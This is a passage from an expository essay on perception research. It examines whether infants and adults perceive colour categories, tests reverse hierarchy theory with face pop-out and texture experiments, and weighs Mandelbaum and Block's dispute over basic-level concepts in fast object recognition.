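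The eye-movement experiment is better evidence of perception, because the patch and its background were visible together. Green offers another explanation, based on Feldman and colleagues' model of vowels. If the visual system treats certain central shades of blue and green as more likely than others, it will shift its estimates towards them, much as the listener with two groups of tones did. A blue and a green on either side of the border will then stand out from each other more than two blues the same distance apart, so babies will find the patch faster.

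This visual system represents only exact shades, some of which it has shifted, and never has to represent blue in general. The category is implicit in the sense introduced earlier, as it is in a photograph of green grass.

Adults show a bias of this kind. Bae and colleagues asked people to match a coloured square on a colour wheel, and their choices leaned towards the shades that other people had rated as the best examples of colour words. The bias appeared even while the square was visible and grew when people had to remember the colour. The researchers' model included explicit categories, but they acknowledged that a bias towards central shades might produce the same results without explicit categories.

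Some evidence conflicts with a simple pull towards central shades. In *Representational shifts made visible*, Kelly and Heit (2014) tested 205 people's recognition of colour patches after half a second or five seconds, and found that remembered hues shifted *away* from the best example of their category. Still, Green needs only to show that the infant results have a reasonable explanation without explicit categories, and he doesn't claim that his explanation is the right one.

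### Do the babies lack the concepts?

Green objects to the second premise because a baby may notice a colour change without being surprised by it. Objects often seem to change colour as they move into shadow, so a baby might reasonably treat such a change as unimportant. Alternatively, the baby might apply a concept to each colour but fail to compare the two colours. Block's argument requires that the baby applied no colour concept at all, but the lack of surprise doesn't favour this explanation over the other two.

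The experimenters may have compared a striking change of shape with a less striking change of colour. Kaldy and Blaser tried to correct for this with nine-month-olds. They first measured how often babies looked at one object before another, and used the results to choose a colour difference and a shape difference that attracted attention equally. They then showed a new group of babies an object, hid it behind a screen for two seconds, and revealed either the same object or a changed one.

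These babies looked longer after both kinds of change, though nobody had taught them that colour mattered. Their reaction to the colour change lasted for three test trials, while their reaction to the shape change faded after the first. Woods and Wilcox found that babies of seven and a half months reacted when a ball changed in both colour and brightness, but not when it changed in only one.

Green concludes that babies probably apply colour concepts without training but react only to changes that seem important. He reads Wilcox's training results the same way, because watching someone use two cups a few times could more easily prompt babies to start using a concept they already have than teach them a new one.

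These experiments weaken Block's second premise, but they are less convincing as evidence that babies have concepts of colour *categories*. A baby who looks longer when a yellow object comes back redder must have kept some record of its colour, but that record could be of the exact shade. Green also assumes that babies' expectations about objects involve concepts. That is fair in a reply to Block, whose argument needs the same assumption, but someone who rejects it can accept all the results without concluding that babies have any concepts of colour.

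### Categories before communication

If Block is right, the added-category claim gains some support, because even babies would see colours in categories. But his conclusion would pose a problem for Ahissar and colleagues, who trace perceptual categories to the need to communicate, because four-month-old babies cannot yet report what they see in words. They could reply that evolution prepared these categories for later communication, or that babies already communicate in simpler ways, but the categories would still exist before any verbal report.

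They could also deny that the babies' perception is conscious in their sense. Block thinks it is conscious, because babies get bored with a repeated colour, look away and become interested again when a new one appears. The inference seems reasonable, but it relies on behaviour other than verbal report. Anyone who accepts it can't also hold that "conscious" and "reportable" mean the same thing, at least if reports have to be in words.

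If Green is right, the infant colour data do not settle whether anyone perceives colour categories. They would support neither the added-category claim nor Weak Conceptualism, and the traditional view, that we see shades and sort them into categories in thought, could still be true. A visual system that favours certain shades might be enough to explain the babies' behaviour.

Macaques encode colour in the same way as humans, so they should share our colour categories if those categories are innate products of vision. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) found instead that the monkeys had no categories in common, though one had a category of its own. Garside and colleagues conclude that the ability to form colour categories may be innate but that shared ones require something like language. This conclusion fits the view of Ahissar and colleagues fairly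 well, but it is hard to reconcile with Skelton's finding that babies seem to share five categories before they can speak. The axes of early colour vision can't easily explain the babies' agreement by themselves, because macaques have the same axes.

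## Experiments on whether the general is seen before the detailed

The colour experiments don't settle whether people see a category along with each shade. Reverse hierarchy theory gives a reason to expect that they do, and that they see the category first. Merav Ahissar and the neuroscientist Shaul Hochstein developed the theory more than twenty years before the 2024 paper, which builds on it. The theory is mainly about scenes and objects, where categories seem more natural than for single tones or shades.

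### From a glance to scrutiny

The visual areas of the cortex form a rough hierarchy. In the first area, V1, each neuron responds to lines of a particular tilt in one small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Later areas combine these signals. Near the top, in the inferotemporal cortex, neurons have large receptive fields and respond to shapes and kinds of object, largely regardless of exact position. If awareness followed the same order, we would see lines first, then shapes, and finally a car.

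In *View from the top*, Hochstein and Ahissar (2002) argue that conscious perception begins at the top of the visual hierarchy and works down. In their theory, signals first travel up the hierarchy automatically and unconsciously. Because awareness begins at the top, our first percept of a scene is general and categorical, which they call "vision at a glance". In "vision with scrutiny", feedback then travels down as the viewer needs it, directing attention to particular neurons in the lower areas and adding the detail they carry to what the viewer consciously sees.

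When you open a kitchen door, neurons in V1 respond almost at once to the edges of every cup, including a small chip in one rim. According to the theory, at first you are aware only of a kitchen with a table and some cups, and you don't notice the chip unless you then look closely at that cup.

The first percept should also be vague about position, because a neuron that responds to a cup anywhere in a large region can't signal exactly where the cup is. An earlier abstract, *The ups and downs of conscious visual perception* (2001), describes this as seeing "what without where". It also suggests that glance and scrutiny may be two ends of a continuum that depends on how many levels of the hierarchy contribute to the percept.

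### Learning the easy cases first

The theory grew out of research on perceptual learning, which is improvement at a perceptual task through practice. *The reverse hierarchy theory of visual perceptual learning* (Ahissar and Hochstein, 2004) describes experiments in which observers looked for one bar tilted differently from the many parallel bars around it. This is very easy when observers have more than a quarter of a second to look. The experimenters made it difficult by flashing the bars briefly and then covering them with a masking pattern. The task was harder when the mask appeared sooner.

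Observers saw easy and hard trials mixed together, but they started to improve on the hard ones only after they had improved substantially on the easy ones. Their learning from easy trials carried over to bars at other tilts, while their learning from hard trials was limited to the tilts and the part of the visual field they had practised with.

Ahissar and Hochstein used this difference to infer where in the brain learning took place. If practice changes only V1 neurons that respond to one tilt in one place, it can't help with a new tilt, because different neurons respond to it. Practice that changes neurons in high visual areas should help with many tilts and positions. They concluded that learning begins in high areas and moves to lower ones only when the task requires their more precise signals.

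Observers who practised only the hardest trials usually learned nothing, but a single long look at the display let them start learning. Ahissar and Hochstein call this the Eureka effect. They compare it to a picture puzzle that looks like meaningless grey and black patches until the viewer suddenly makes out a bearded figure, and from then on sees it immediately.

Ahissar and Hochstein also discuss two difficulties for the theory. The first is that receptive fields vary widely in size within each area. Some high-level neurons have small ones, so learning tied to one position could still take place in high-level areas. The second comes from an experiment by Watanabe and colleagues, in which people got better at discriminating the direction of moving dots that they had neither attended to nor consciously perceived. This learning was specific at first and became more general, the opposite of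 what the theory predicts. Ahissar and Hochstein suggest it resembles adaptation, in which neurons adjust automatically to whatever they are exposed to. They think most learning from deliberate practice still runs from the top down.

Even if they are right, the order in which brain areas change over days of practice may differ from the order in which a scene enters awareness in a fraction of a second. The learning experiments support the more modest claim that beginners often fail because they can't use information their visual system already has. If a person can gain access to that information, she can see more than her first general impression.

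### Do faces pop out?

Visual search gives a more direct test. People look for a target among other items, and the experimenter measures how search time changes as the number of items grows. If each extra picture adds 25 milliseconds, a search through 64 pictures takes 1.2 seconds longer than a search through 16. If the time barely changes, psychologists say that the target "pops out".

Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, published in 1980, attributed pop-out to simple features such as colour or tilt, which the visual system can register everywhere at once. According to the theory, people had to attend to each item in turn to recognise an object made of several features. Reverse hierarchy theory instead attributes all pop-out to high-level visual areas, so a complex category such as a face should be able to pop out too.

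Orit Hershler and Hochstein, in *At first sight* (2005), found that human faces popped out among assorted objects but animal faces did not. In an earlier version of the work, *Vision at a glance* (2002), search times for human faces didn't depend on whether the display held 16 pictures or 64. People also found a face among objects of another kind more easily than they found one of those objects among faces, and they relied on the face as a whole rather than on its parts.

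Rufin VanRullen objected that other objects could pop out too, that the search wasn't holistic, and that a low-level cue explained the result. Any photograph can be broken down into stripe patterns of different widths and tilts. Its amplitude spectrum is the strength of each pattern, and its phase spectrum is where the stripes fall. If faces have a distinctive amplitude spectrum, early visual areas might use that cue to pick one out without recognising it as a face.

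Hershler and Hochstein replied in *With a careful look* (2006) that faces popped out in VanRullen's own first experiment while cars did not. They think his argument about holistic search confused detecting a face with telling whose face it is. To test the low-level explanation, they gave pictures the amplitude spectrum of a face but not its phase. These pictures should have popped out if amplitude were the cue, but they didn't.

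This shows that the amplitude spectrum isn't enough to make a picture pop out, although it might still contribute when the phase is also that of a face. A later experiment makes a purely low-level explanation less likely. In *The wide window of face detection*, Hershler, Golan and colleagues found that people detected faces more easily than dog faces, clocks or cars even when each picture appeared alone in an unpredictable place. Contrast with neighbouring pictures can't explain this advantage.

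Researchers still disagree about how special faces are. *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding* cites some experiments in which people seemed to search for faces one item at a time, and another in which search times for objects also stayed flat as more items were added. If Hershler and Hochstein are right, the visual system can bring at least one complex category to awareness without a slow search. But cars and animal faces didn't pop out in their experiments, so the result can't show that a first glance sorts everything in view. Hochstein has also reported that participants are unaware of the objects they pass over. If the visual system has to process an object such as a clock far enough to reject it as a face, it does some of the sorting unconsciously.

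### Rectangles made of lines

In 2016, Florence Campana and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about consciousness directly. Earlier researchers had mostly used figures devised by David Navon, in which many small letters form one large letter. But a viewer can make out the large letter in a blurred version of the picture without seeing any of the small ones, so people might report the large letter first just because the visual system processes blurry information quickly.

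Campana and colleagues designed a picture in which the viewer's brain has to process the parts before it can find the whole. According to *Cumulative inhibition in neural networks*, they used circular patches of short lines on a grey background. The lines in a central rectangle were parallel and the lines around it had random tilts, and only this difference made the rectangle visible. The experimenters could vary the rectangle's tilt separately from the tilt of its lines, so a rectangle leaning left could be made of lines leaning right. Urai (2016), one of the experimenters, writes in *New paper* that they checked that blurry information didn't reveal the rectangle.

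In one task, participants chose between answers about the tilt of either the rectangle or the lines, and they were consistently faster for the rectangle. In another, they freely described what they saw, and they mostly described the rectangle. People who mentioned it more often and more quickly also judged its tilt faster and more accurately when asked. So the descriptions reflected how well people saw the rectangle, not just a habit of describing big things first.

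For the lines, what people mentioned spontaneously did not correlate with how well they performed. This is harder to interpret because, if people rarely mentioned the lines, their descriptions may have varied too little to correlate with anything.

The experimenters also recorded participants' brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. A computer program could identify the rectangle's tilt from the early activity, both when participants were judging the rectangle and when they were judging the lines. The brain apparently works out the overall shape automatically. Urai concludes that people need additional attention to retrieve the details.

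The order of the answers fits reverse hierarchy theory well, but a faster answer doesn't prove earlier awareness. People might notice the lines and the rectangle together and find the rectangle easier to judge. A fast answer about a whole also doesn't always require the top of the hierarchy. *Rapid Processing of a Global Feature in the ON Visual Pathways of Behaving Monkeys* reports that monkeys detected whether a shape had a hole faster than they detected changes in line segments or colour. The researchers suggest that early visual pathways extract this property in parallel with local features. Campana's pictures make that explanation unlikely for the rectangle, but it may apply to many ordinary objects.

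### How attention and memory affect the order

If anatomy made general content always reach awareness first, changing the viewer's task shouldn't much affect the order. In *Selective Attention Dynamically Modulates the Hierarchical Order of Perceptual and Conceptual Representations*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how attention affects the order in which the brain represents different features. They analysed MEG recordings from 27 people looking at pictures of animals and everyday objects. Before each block, participants learned which of three questions to answer: whether the picture was in colour or greyscale, whether it showed something animate, or whether the thing shown was big or small in real life.

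The researchers then used pattern-recognition programs to find when each feature first appeared in the signals recorded over the visual cortex, at the back of the head.

| Question | Average response time | Which feature appeared first |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale? | 699 ms | Colour, before animacy and size |
| Animate or inanimate? | 770 ms | Animacy, before colour and size |
| Big or small? | 798 ms | Size before colour, but no reliable difference between size and animacy |

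Attention therefore reversed the order in which colour and the two conceptual features appeared in the brain. But people still answered the colour question fastest, even though evidence about animacy and size accumulated faster in the researchers' statistical model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the slower answers mainly to people needing more evidence before they decided.

The exact timings depend on how long a feature's signal must stay above a threshold before the feature counts as present. The researchers required 20 milliseconds because this gave onset times closest to those in earlier work. Requiring a longer signal made the onsets later and the differences between features less clear, but the general pattern remained.

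These results don't contradict Campana's. Her team found that the brain works out the overall shape whatever the task, and Zhou and colleagues found that the task affects when different kinds of information appear. Whether a picture is in colour is also a property of the whole picture, so their experiment didn't compare the general with the local. It is evidence against a fixed order, whether simple features come before concepts or after them. Since nobody asked participants when they became aware of each feature, the recordings can't show what they consciously saw first.

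In 2017, Stephanie Ding, Ning Qian, Misha Tsodyks and a colleague published an experiment on how people reproduce the tilt of lines from memory. The Zuckerman Institute's *The Human Brain Recalls Visual Features in Reverse Order Than It Detects* describes the method. Twelve people saw a line at 50 degrees for half a second and, after it vanished, moved two dots to show its angle. They did this about fifty times, then repeated the task with a line at 53 degrees. Finally, they saw both lines together and reproduced both angles.

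If each remembered angle is typically off by 5 degrees and the two errors are independent, a participant should put the lines in the wrong order on about a third of trials, because the errors will often outweigh the 3-degree difference in angle. Participants made this mistake much less often. They seemed to remember which line was steeper and adjust both angles to fit.

Suppose a participant's noisy memory gives 52 degrees for the first line and 51 for the second, but she is sure that the second was steeper. If she combines the two kinds of information in the best statistical way, and has no other expectations about the lines, she will report about 49 and 54 degrees. The general relation constrains the details, as in the model Qian's team proposed.

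The lines had disappeared before participants answered, so the experiment may be about memory rather than seeing. In *Evidence that neural information flow is reversed between object perception and object reconstruction from memory*, Linde-Domingo and colleagues found that people processed perceptual detail before meaning when they looked at an object, and in the reverse order when they remembered it. Qian's team presented its model as an account of perception itself, which is reasonable if perceiving involves interpreting signals that have already arrived. But that view makes it hard to separate perception from memory.

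How people reported the angles matters more for the categorical thesis. "Steeper" is a category in the sense that a line either is or isn't steeper than another, but participants placed the dots at particular angles. Their sense of which line was steeper corrected those angles without replacing them, much as learned categories shift a tone's estimated pitch in the model by Feldman and colleagues.

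### General content and categories

Most of these experiments compare the whole with its parts, while Ahissar and colleagues' thesis is about categories. The two contrasts are independent, as these examples show.

| | A kind of thing | A matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| The whole | The scene is a forest | The average height of the trees |
| A part | One of the small letters is an S | The exact tilt of one line |

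Like the height of the trees, the tilt of Campana's rectangle is a property of the whole shape and can take any value. If people become aware of the tilt before the lines, their first percept is global, but it needn't be categorical. Participants chose between set answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether they saw an exact tilt or just "leaning left".

At the Vision Sciences Society's 2021 symposium *Feedforward & Recurrent Streams in Visual Perception*, Hochstein described research in which people could judge the mean of a set of items without knowing the individual items. He counts this as perceiving the gist, but a mean size or tilt is a magnitude. So even if the gist always comes first, some of it may be analog rather than categorical.

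Patients also show that the two contrasts do not always coincide. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a person with Bálint syndrome, a disorder in which people have trouble seeing more than one thing at a time. Over several months of testing with Navon's figures, this patient reported only the small letters and never the large one. The patient was evidently aware of parts without the whole, but still recognised each part as a letter. By contrast, Hochstein says that people with neglect, who tend to overlook things on one side, do well on tasks that require only a general impression. This fits reverse hierarchy theory, since their difficulty is with focused attention to detail. The patient with Bálint syndrome fits the theory less easily, unless a small letter counts as a high-level object.

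Victor Lamme (2020) argues in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* that the brain can categorise things a person doesn't see. He ties conscious seeing to perceptual organisation, which includes grouping parts and separating a figure from its background. If he is right, every conscious percept might still include a category that the brain had already worked out. But settling on a category couldn't be what makes the percept conscious, contrary to what Ahissar and colleagues' account of attractors suggests.

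People may also see specific things sooner than reverse hierarchy theory implies. Chuyin, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *What can we experience and report on a rapidly presented image?*, analysed answers from 600 people who saw unexpected pictures for 67, 133 or 267 milliseconds, each followed by a mask, and could type up to five words about each. After one picture shown for 67 milliseconds, six people in a group of ten typed "eiffel-tower", a word that nobody used at that duration for any of the other 419 pictures. For other pictures, several people named small things such as an apron. Some distinctive words, like "paris", describe the whole scene, so a specific word isn't always evidence of local detail. Still, the answers suggest that people take in more than a coarse gist at first glance. This doesn't count against the view that conscious perception is always categorical, because specific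 things such as aprons are also categories.

The first percept may therefore be specific, and a general percept may be continuous. In reverse hierarchy theory, the first percept is also categorical, which makes the theory relevant to the added-category claim. If every percept begins with a category, and scrutiny adds detail without removing that category, then every conscious percept includes a category. Face pop-out supports the first assumption for one category, but the texture experiment hardly tests it.

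The picture puzzle of the bearded figure is a possible exception. Before the viewer finds the figure, she consciously sees grey and black regions with particular shapes but can't tell what they depict. A defender of the theory could reply that she has some general impression, such as "a blotchy picture", before she examines the patches. This is more convincing than replying that she has categorised the regions as "patches", a category too broad to count. To test whether the general impression comes first, experimenters would have to measure what people see in the first moments of looking at such a picture.

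The claim that people perceive only categories is harder to defend, because perceiving categories first doesn't rule out perceiving details later. Hochstein and Ahissar write that scrutiny works by "incorporating into conscious perception detailed information" from low-level areas. This is how they explain fine discriminations, which a coarse category couldn't support. Taken literally, their theory implies that people become conscious of more than categories, even if they need time and attention to do so.

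Ahissar and colleagues could try to avoid the conflict by adding to reverse hierarchy theory the claim that each round of feedback ends in a new category, but the perceptual learning experiments don't support this addition. On this view, a viewer would first see "a line", then "a tilted line", then "a line tilted slightly left". The theory's feedback loops between high and low visual areas could work this way, and that would explain why people can put so much of what they notice into words. However, the responses of V1 neurons change gradually as a line tilts, and nothing in the theory implies that the brain must sort these signals into categories before a person can be aware of them.

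## Fast recognition and the basic level of categories

According to reverse hierarchy theory, people see the general content of a scene before its details, but that does not settle how general the first category is. When a beagle runs into a room, a person might first see it as an animal, a dog or a beagle. In 1976, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her co-workers argued that "dog" usually comes to mind first. They called this middle level of a taxonomy the basic level, with the superordinate level ("animal") above it and the subordinate level ("beagle") below.

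The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued in *Seeing and Conceptualizing* (2018) that vision itself delivers basic-level concepts, so people don't have to see a shape first and then work out in thought that it is a dog. His case rests largely on how fast people recognise things. If he is right, the added-category claim gains a good deal of support, because people would normally see what kind of thing an object is as soon as they saw it.

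### What makes a level basic

Rosch thought the basic level is the most useful because it adds the most information. If you learn that an animal is in the next room, you still know very little about how it looks. Learning that it is a dog tells you it has fur, four legs, a tail and a bark, while learning that it is a beagle adds much less.

Children learn basic-level names first, and adults use them most often. In the usual laboratory test, people read a category name, see a picture and say whether the two match. They are generally quickest with basic-level names. *A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification* describes such tests as the strongest evidence for a basic-level advantage.

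Shape could explain how vision identifies basic-level categories without help from thought. Mandelbaum (2024) points out in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block* that these are the most abstract categories people can still detect by shape. Finches and treecreepers have different beaks but much the same outline, whereas birds and fish have very different ones. Furniture has no typical outline, so a system that sorted things by overall shape could identify chairs and lamps but not furniture in general.

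People do not always recognise an object at the basic level first. They tend to recognise a peacock as a peacock before they think of it as a bird, and dog breeders identify a beagle as readily as other people identify a dog. Some psychologists therefore call the level a person reaches first for a given object the "entry level". Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, suggests replacing the three levels with a fine-grained scale of how specific a category is.

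### The argument from speed

Mandelbaum follows Jerry Fodor in treating vision as a module, a specialised system that works quickly and draws on only a limited store of information. He argues that people recognise objects too fast for vision to produce a bare shape first and for a later stage of thought to then find the right concept. He concludes that the output of vision must already include the concept, though he doesn't claim that all of that output is conceptual.

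Mandelbaum also appeals to the function of modules. A module for spotting snakes is useful because it makes people jump back, and this benefit outweighs the occasional jump back from a garden hose. Mandelbaum thinks the module can do this only if it outputs the concept of a snake and not just a snake-like shape. But a direct link from the shape to the jump would seem to work equally well, so his argument has to rest mainly on the evidence about speed.

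In 2014, Mary Potter and colleagues showed people 6 or 12 photographs in rapid succession, each for as little as 13 milliseconds. Just before or just after the series, participants read a description, such as "swan", "traffic jam" or "bear catching fish", and said whether any of the pictures had matched it. They did better than chance even at 13 milliseconds. The picture's position in the series made little difference, so they can't have managed this by watching only the first one.

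Each photograph also masked the one before it, interfering with the brain's processing of the earlier picture. If the mask stopped that processing completely, the brain would have had only 13 milliseconds to recognise a swan, which is hardly enough time for a separate stage of thought.

### Why a short exposure does not mean short processing

Block objects that the mask doesn't stop the processing. The brain can work on a picture (processing time) for much longer than the picture is on the screen (exposure time), just as film exposed for a hundredth of a second takes minutes to develop.

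Suppose the swan is the third of six pictures and the description comes afterwards. The swan and the three pictures after it take 52 milliseconds, and then the screen stays blank for 200. The viewer's brain has had about a quarter of a second to work on the swan before she starts to read the description, and she can take as long as she likes to answer. In brain recordings discussed below, information about an object's category appeared about 50 milliseconds after the picture did. At Potter's fastest speed, three more pictures would have appeared by then, so the brain must be able to keep processing a picture after others have replaced it.

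Potter's team explain how this is possible by comparing vision to a car wash, a metaphor from the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe. One car can be dried while another is being washed, and they get in each other's way only if both need the same machine at once. Bacon-Macé and colleagues (2005) describe a similar scheme, pipeline processing, in which all the stages can work at the same time. A new picture can then weaken the processing of the previous one without ending it.

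Block points out that the car wash might produce percepts without concepts, which the viewer then conceptualises while she waits for the description and thinks about her answer. Or it might produce percepts that already include concepts, as Mandelbaum believes. Potter's results fit both possibilities, because viewers had time to conceptualise the percepts before answering.

Block also thinks Potter's pictures masked one another rather weakly. In 2016, Maguire and Howe repeated the experiment with four kinds of mask. The table shows the shortest exposure at which people still did better than chance, as Mandelbaum reports it.

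| Mask | Shortest successful exposure |
|---|---|
| Landscapes | 13 ms |
| Visual noise | 13 ms |
| Geometric patterns | 27 ms |
| Coloured lines | 53 ms |

Block stresses the last row. Mandelbaum replies that the original result held up with two of the four masks and that 53 milliseconds is still very short. He adds that Howe later used the same coloured lines and found that people could categorise natural scenes after 31 milliseconds.

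Mandelbaum is right that the exposures are very short, but this doesn't help his argument much. If the threshold depends on the mask, then the brain must still be processing the picture when the mask arrives, and some masks must disrupt that processing more than others, which is what Block's argument requires. Whether the threshold is 13 or 53 milliseconds, it doesn't measure how long recognition takes.

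Block also cites an experiment by Loschky and colleagues in which, at 82 milliseconds, a meaningless pattern with the texture of a natural scene masked a picture almost as well as a real scene did. He infers that the brain hadn't yet reached the picture's meaning, because if it had, a meaningful mask should have interfered more. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that concepts interfere with one another the way shapes and textures do.

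### Eye movements in a tenth of a second

In his 2024 review, Mandelbaum writes that his view doesn't depend on Potter's experiment, and he turns to studies that measure the time from picture to response. In 2006, Kirchner and Thorpe showed people two pictures side by side and asked them to look towards the one with an animal. The median time for a correct eye movement was 228 milliseconds, but about half the participants did better than chance with movements as fast as 150 milliseconds. Kirchner and Thorpe put the minimum at 120 milliseconds. Since the brain needs 20 to 25 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement, this leaves 100 milliseconds or less for vision.

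Crouzet and colleagues found in 2010 that people can look towards a face in about 100 milliseconds. Participants tended to look at the face even when they were supposed to find a vehicle, which Mandelbaum takes as a sign of a face module.

These experiments avoid the problem with exposure time, because any processing that happens after a participant responds can't affect the response. But Block has two other explanations. Participants knew what to look for, so they could use the concept of an animal beforehand to prepare their visual system, which then only needed to detect some visual feature typical of animals. Animals have more curved outlines than most artefacts, for instance, and Bria Long, Talia Konkle and colleagues made scrambled pictures that keep such cues even though viewers can't tell what the objects are.

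A conference abstract, *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, supports Block's second explanation. The researchers turned photographs of objects into texture images of varying complexity. Even with the simplest images, people could tell some categories apart better than chance, and they did best with broad categories and natural objects. A fast eye movement towards an animal may therefore be a response to texture or curvature.

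It is also doubtful whether the fastest eye movements reflect conscious perception. People who look at a face when they are trying to find a car haven't chosen to look at it, and the movement may begin before they are aware of either picture. In Ahissar and colleagues' theory, eye movements don't require a digital step, so it would be odd to use them as evidence for conscious categories.

### Knowing that it is there and knowing what it is

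Mandelbaum now thinks the best evidence for basic-level concepts in vision comes from Grill-Spector and Kanwisher (2005), in *Visual Recognition*. They tested whether people detect an object before they work out what it is. Participants saw greyscale photographs for between 17 and 167 milliseconds, each followed immediately by a mask. In the detection task, they said whether the picture showed an object or a scrambled texture. In the categorization task, they named the object as one of ten basic-level kinds, such as a bird, a car or a flower. In a third task, they identified a more specific kind, such as a pigeon among other birds.

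People were about equally accurate at detecting objects and categorising them at every exposure, even though detection had two possible answers and categorisation had ten. Specific identification was less accurate at exposures of 33, 50 and 68 milliseconds. In a second experiment, every task had two possible answers, which made response times comparable. People detected and categorised objects equally quickly. This was also true without a mask, when specific identification took about 100 milliseconds longer.

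Detecting an object and categorizing it could take the same time on average and still be separate processes. To test this, Grill-Spector and Kanwisher asked 12 people to do both tasks on each trial. An object appeared for 17 or 33 milliseconds in one of two intervals, and a pattern of random dots appeared in the other. Participants said which interval had contained the object and whether it was a car or a face. If they had sometimes detected an object without knowing its kind, they should have chosen the right interval more often than chance on trials where they got the kind wrong. They were at chance on those trials, and they were also at chance on the kind when they chose the wrong interval.

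This experiment is better evidence for the added-category claim than Potter's, because it compares knowing what something is with seeing it at all. Mandelbaum asks why categorization takes no extra time and causes no extra errors if it happens after perception, which is hard for Block to answer for these pictures. Block replies that noise masks like the ones used here are weak at short exposures, but this doesn't explain why performance on the two tasks matched when there was no mask.

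However, the match does not hold in other conditions. Even in the original study, people were worse at telling dogs from other animals than at detecting dogs. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher concluded that the category people extract along with detection is "slightly coarser than the basic level". Three years later, Michael Mack and colleagues tested upside-down and blurred objects. According to their research network, the Temporal Dynamics Learning Center, people could detect these objects before they could categorise them. Bowers and Jones also argued in 2008 that detecting objects is easier than categorising them.

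Something similar may happen with whole scenes. *Object-Based Information Predicts Delayed Neural Decoding of Scenes*, by Ruth, Rosenberg and Greene, cites a 2025 study by Aronson and colleagues in which scenes rich in meaning had an early advantage in detection but a later disadvantage in categorization.

So detection and categorization are separable, although they usually coincide for clear, upright objects. An upside-down chair that someone can see but can't yet recognize looks like a counterexample to the claim that every conscious percept includes a basic-level category. A defender could say that the viewer has put it in a broader category, such as "piece of furniture" or "solid thing". "Furniture" is a real category, but it has no typical shape, so it isn't clear how anyone could see something as furniture before seeing it as a chair. "Solid thing" is too broad to count as a category.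 It also matters whether the participants were aware of a definite object or only felt that something was there, which a choice between two buttons can't show.

### "Banana" or "fruit", "animal" or "bird"

Another difficulty for Mandelbaum is that people don't always categorize things at the basic level first. Experiments have produced conflicting results, and differences in their design seem to explain much of the conflict.

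Potter and Hagmann (2014), in *Banana or fruit?*, found an advantage for the basic level. Their 32 participants saw sequences of six pictures, each shown for 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds, and said whether any picture matched a given name. The name was either basic, such as "tiger", or superordinate, such as "four-footed animal". Half the participants read it before the sequence and half read it afterwards.

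The researchers measured accuracy with d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often people say yes when the target is there with how often they say yes when it isn't. Somebody who says yes on 50 per cent of trials with a target and 16 per cent of trials without one has a d′ of about 1, and somebody who guesses has a d′ of zero. The average was 1.30 for basic names and 1.08 for superordinate ones. People did better than chance at all four speeds, but at 13 milliseconds they could correctly name or describe the target on only 19 per cent of the trials that had one, compared with 66 per cent at 80 milliseconds.

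The advantage was clear when people read the name beforehand, but small and uncertain when they read it afterwards. Potter and Hagmann think it was smaller afterwards because people had already seen, say, a pig, and could easily infer that a pig is a four-footed animal. If they had seen only "a four-footed animal", they should often have said yes correctly but been unable to write down which animal it was. This happened about as often as people said yes when there was no target, so these answers were probably guesses. Wrong answers also rarely named something similar to the target. Potter and Hagmann can't rule out that the broader category came first and that the basic one replaced it before anyone became aware of it.

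In other experiments, people recognise the broader category faster. Macé and colleagues reported in 2009 that people spot an animal faster than a bird, and several later studies found the same. According to Mack's *The Dynamics of Categorization* (2011), people are usually fastest to recognise a dog as a dog, but when they see the picture for less than 30 milliseconds, they recognise it faster as an animal.

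Exposure time can't be the whole explanation, since Potter and Hagmann found a basic-level advantage at 13 milliseconds, and the opposite result also occurs with longer exposures. Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025), in *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, showed 20 people pictures for 150 milliseconds without a mask. Participants answered "animal or not?" in some blocks and "bird or not?" in others, and were faster and more accurate with "animal".

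The two studies differed in what participants had to tell apart and in how often the target category changed. In Poncet's bird task, half of the pictures without a bird showed other animals, and it is harder to tell a bird from a dog than from a bus. In the animal task, all the non-targets were vehicles. When the target was a dog, for example, Potter and Hagmann never included another animal of the same broad kind, so participants didn't have to rule out foxes. Poncet's participants also looked for the same category for 200 trials in a row, which gave them time to settle on useful visual cues, while Potter and Hagmann's had a new category on every trial.

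In a simple model, a difficult discrimination can take longer than an easy one even if the evidence for both starts to arrive at the same time. Suppose a person answers once she has collected 100 units of evidence. If she collects 0.5 units per millisecond for "animal" and 0.4 for "bird", she needs 200 milliseconds for the first decision and 250 for the second. Poncet and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model of this kind and found that the tasks differed mainly in how fast people gathered evidence, not in how much they required.

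Their recordings of electrical brain activity also depended on the task. Signals for birds barely differed from those for other animals when people were looking for animals, but clearly differed when they were looking for birds. This effect of the task was reliable from about 245 milliseconds. Signals for animals and vehicles differed from about 120 milliseconds in both tasks. People may therefore get the finer category only when they need it, which fits vision with scrutiny better than it fits a module that always outputs "bird".

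Greene and Rohan (2025), in *The brain prioritizes the basic level of object category abstraction*, reached a different conclusion. They recorded brain activity while people looked at 1,080 pictures of large inanimate objects and watched for repeats of a category. The basic level accounted for much more of the pattern in the recordings than the other two levels did, starting at around 50 milliseconds. But the three levels didn't differ reliably in when they first appeared, so the result doesn't show that the basic level came first. Members of a basic-level category also share a shape, so the early signal might partly reflect shape.

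In some cases, the studies seem to disagree only because they assign the same category to different levels. Macé and Poncet treat "bird" as a basic-level category, while Potter and Hagmann count it as superordinate and "duck" as basic. People could be faster with "animal" than with "bird" in one task and better with "duck" than with "bird" in another without contradiction.

### Is the speed of the basic level true by definition?

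Block also objects that psychologists define the basic level partly by speed. "Flower" counts as basic and "rose" doesn't partly because people apply "flower" faster. If so, we should expect basic-level categorization to be fast, and we don't need a special output of vision to explain its speed. He adds that many of Potter's descriptions, such as "bear catching fish", aren't basic-level terms, because they describe actions.

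Mandelbaum replies that the basic level has other distinguishing features. Its concepts lie in the middle of a taxonomy, children acquire them early, and their names are usually simple words. None of these features guarantees fast recognition. He thinks that "bear catching fish" even supports his view, because it relates two basic-level categories, which suggests that vision can deliver relations as well as concepts.

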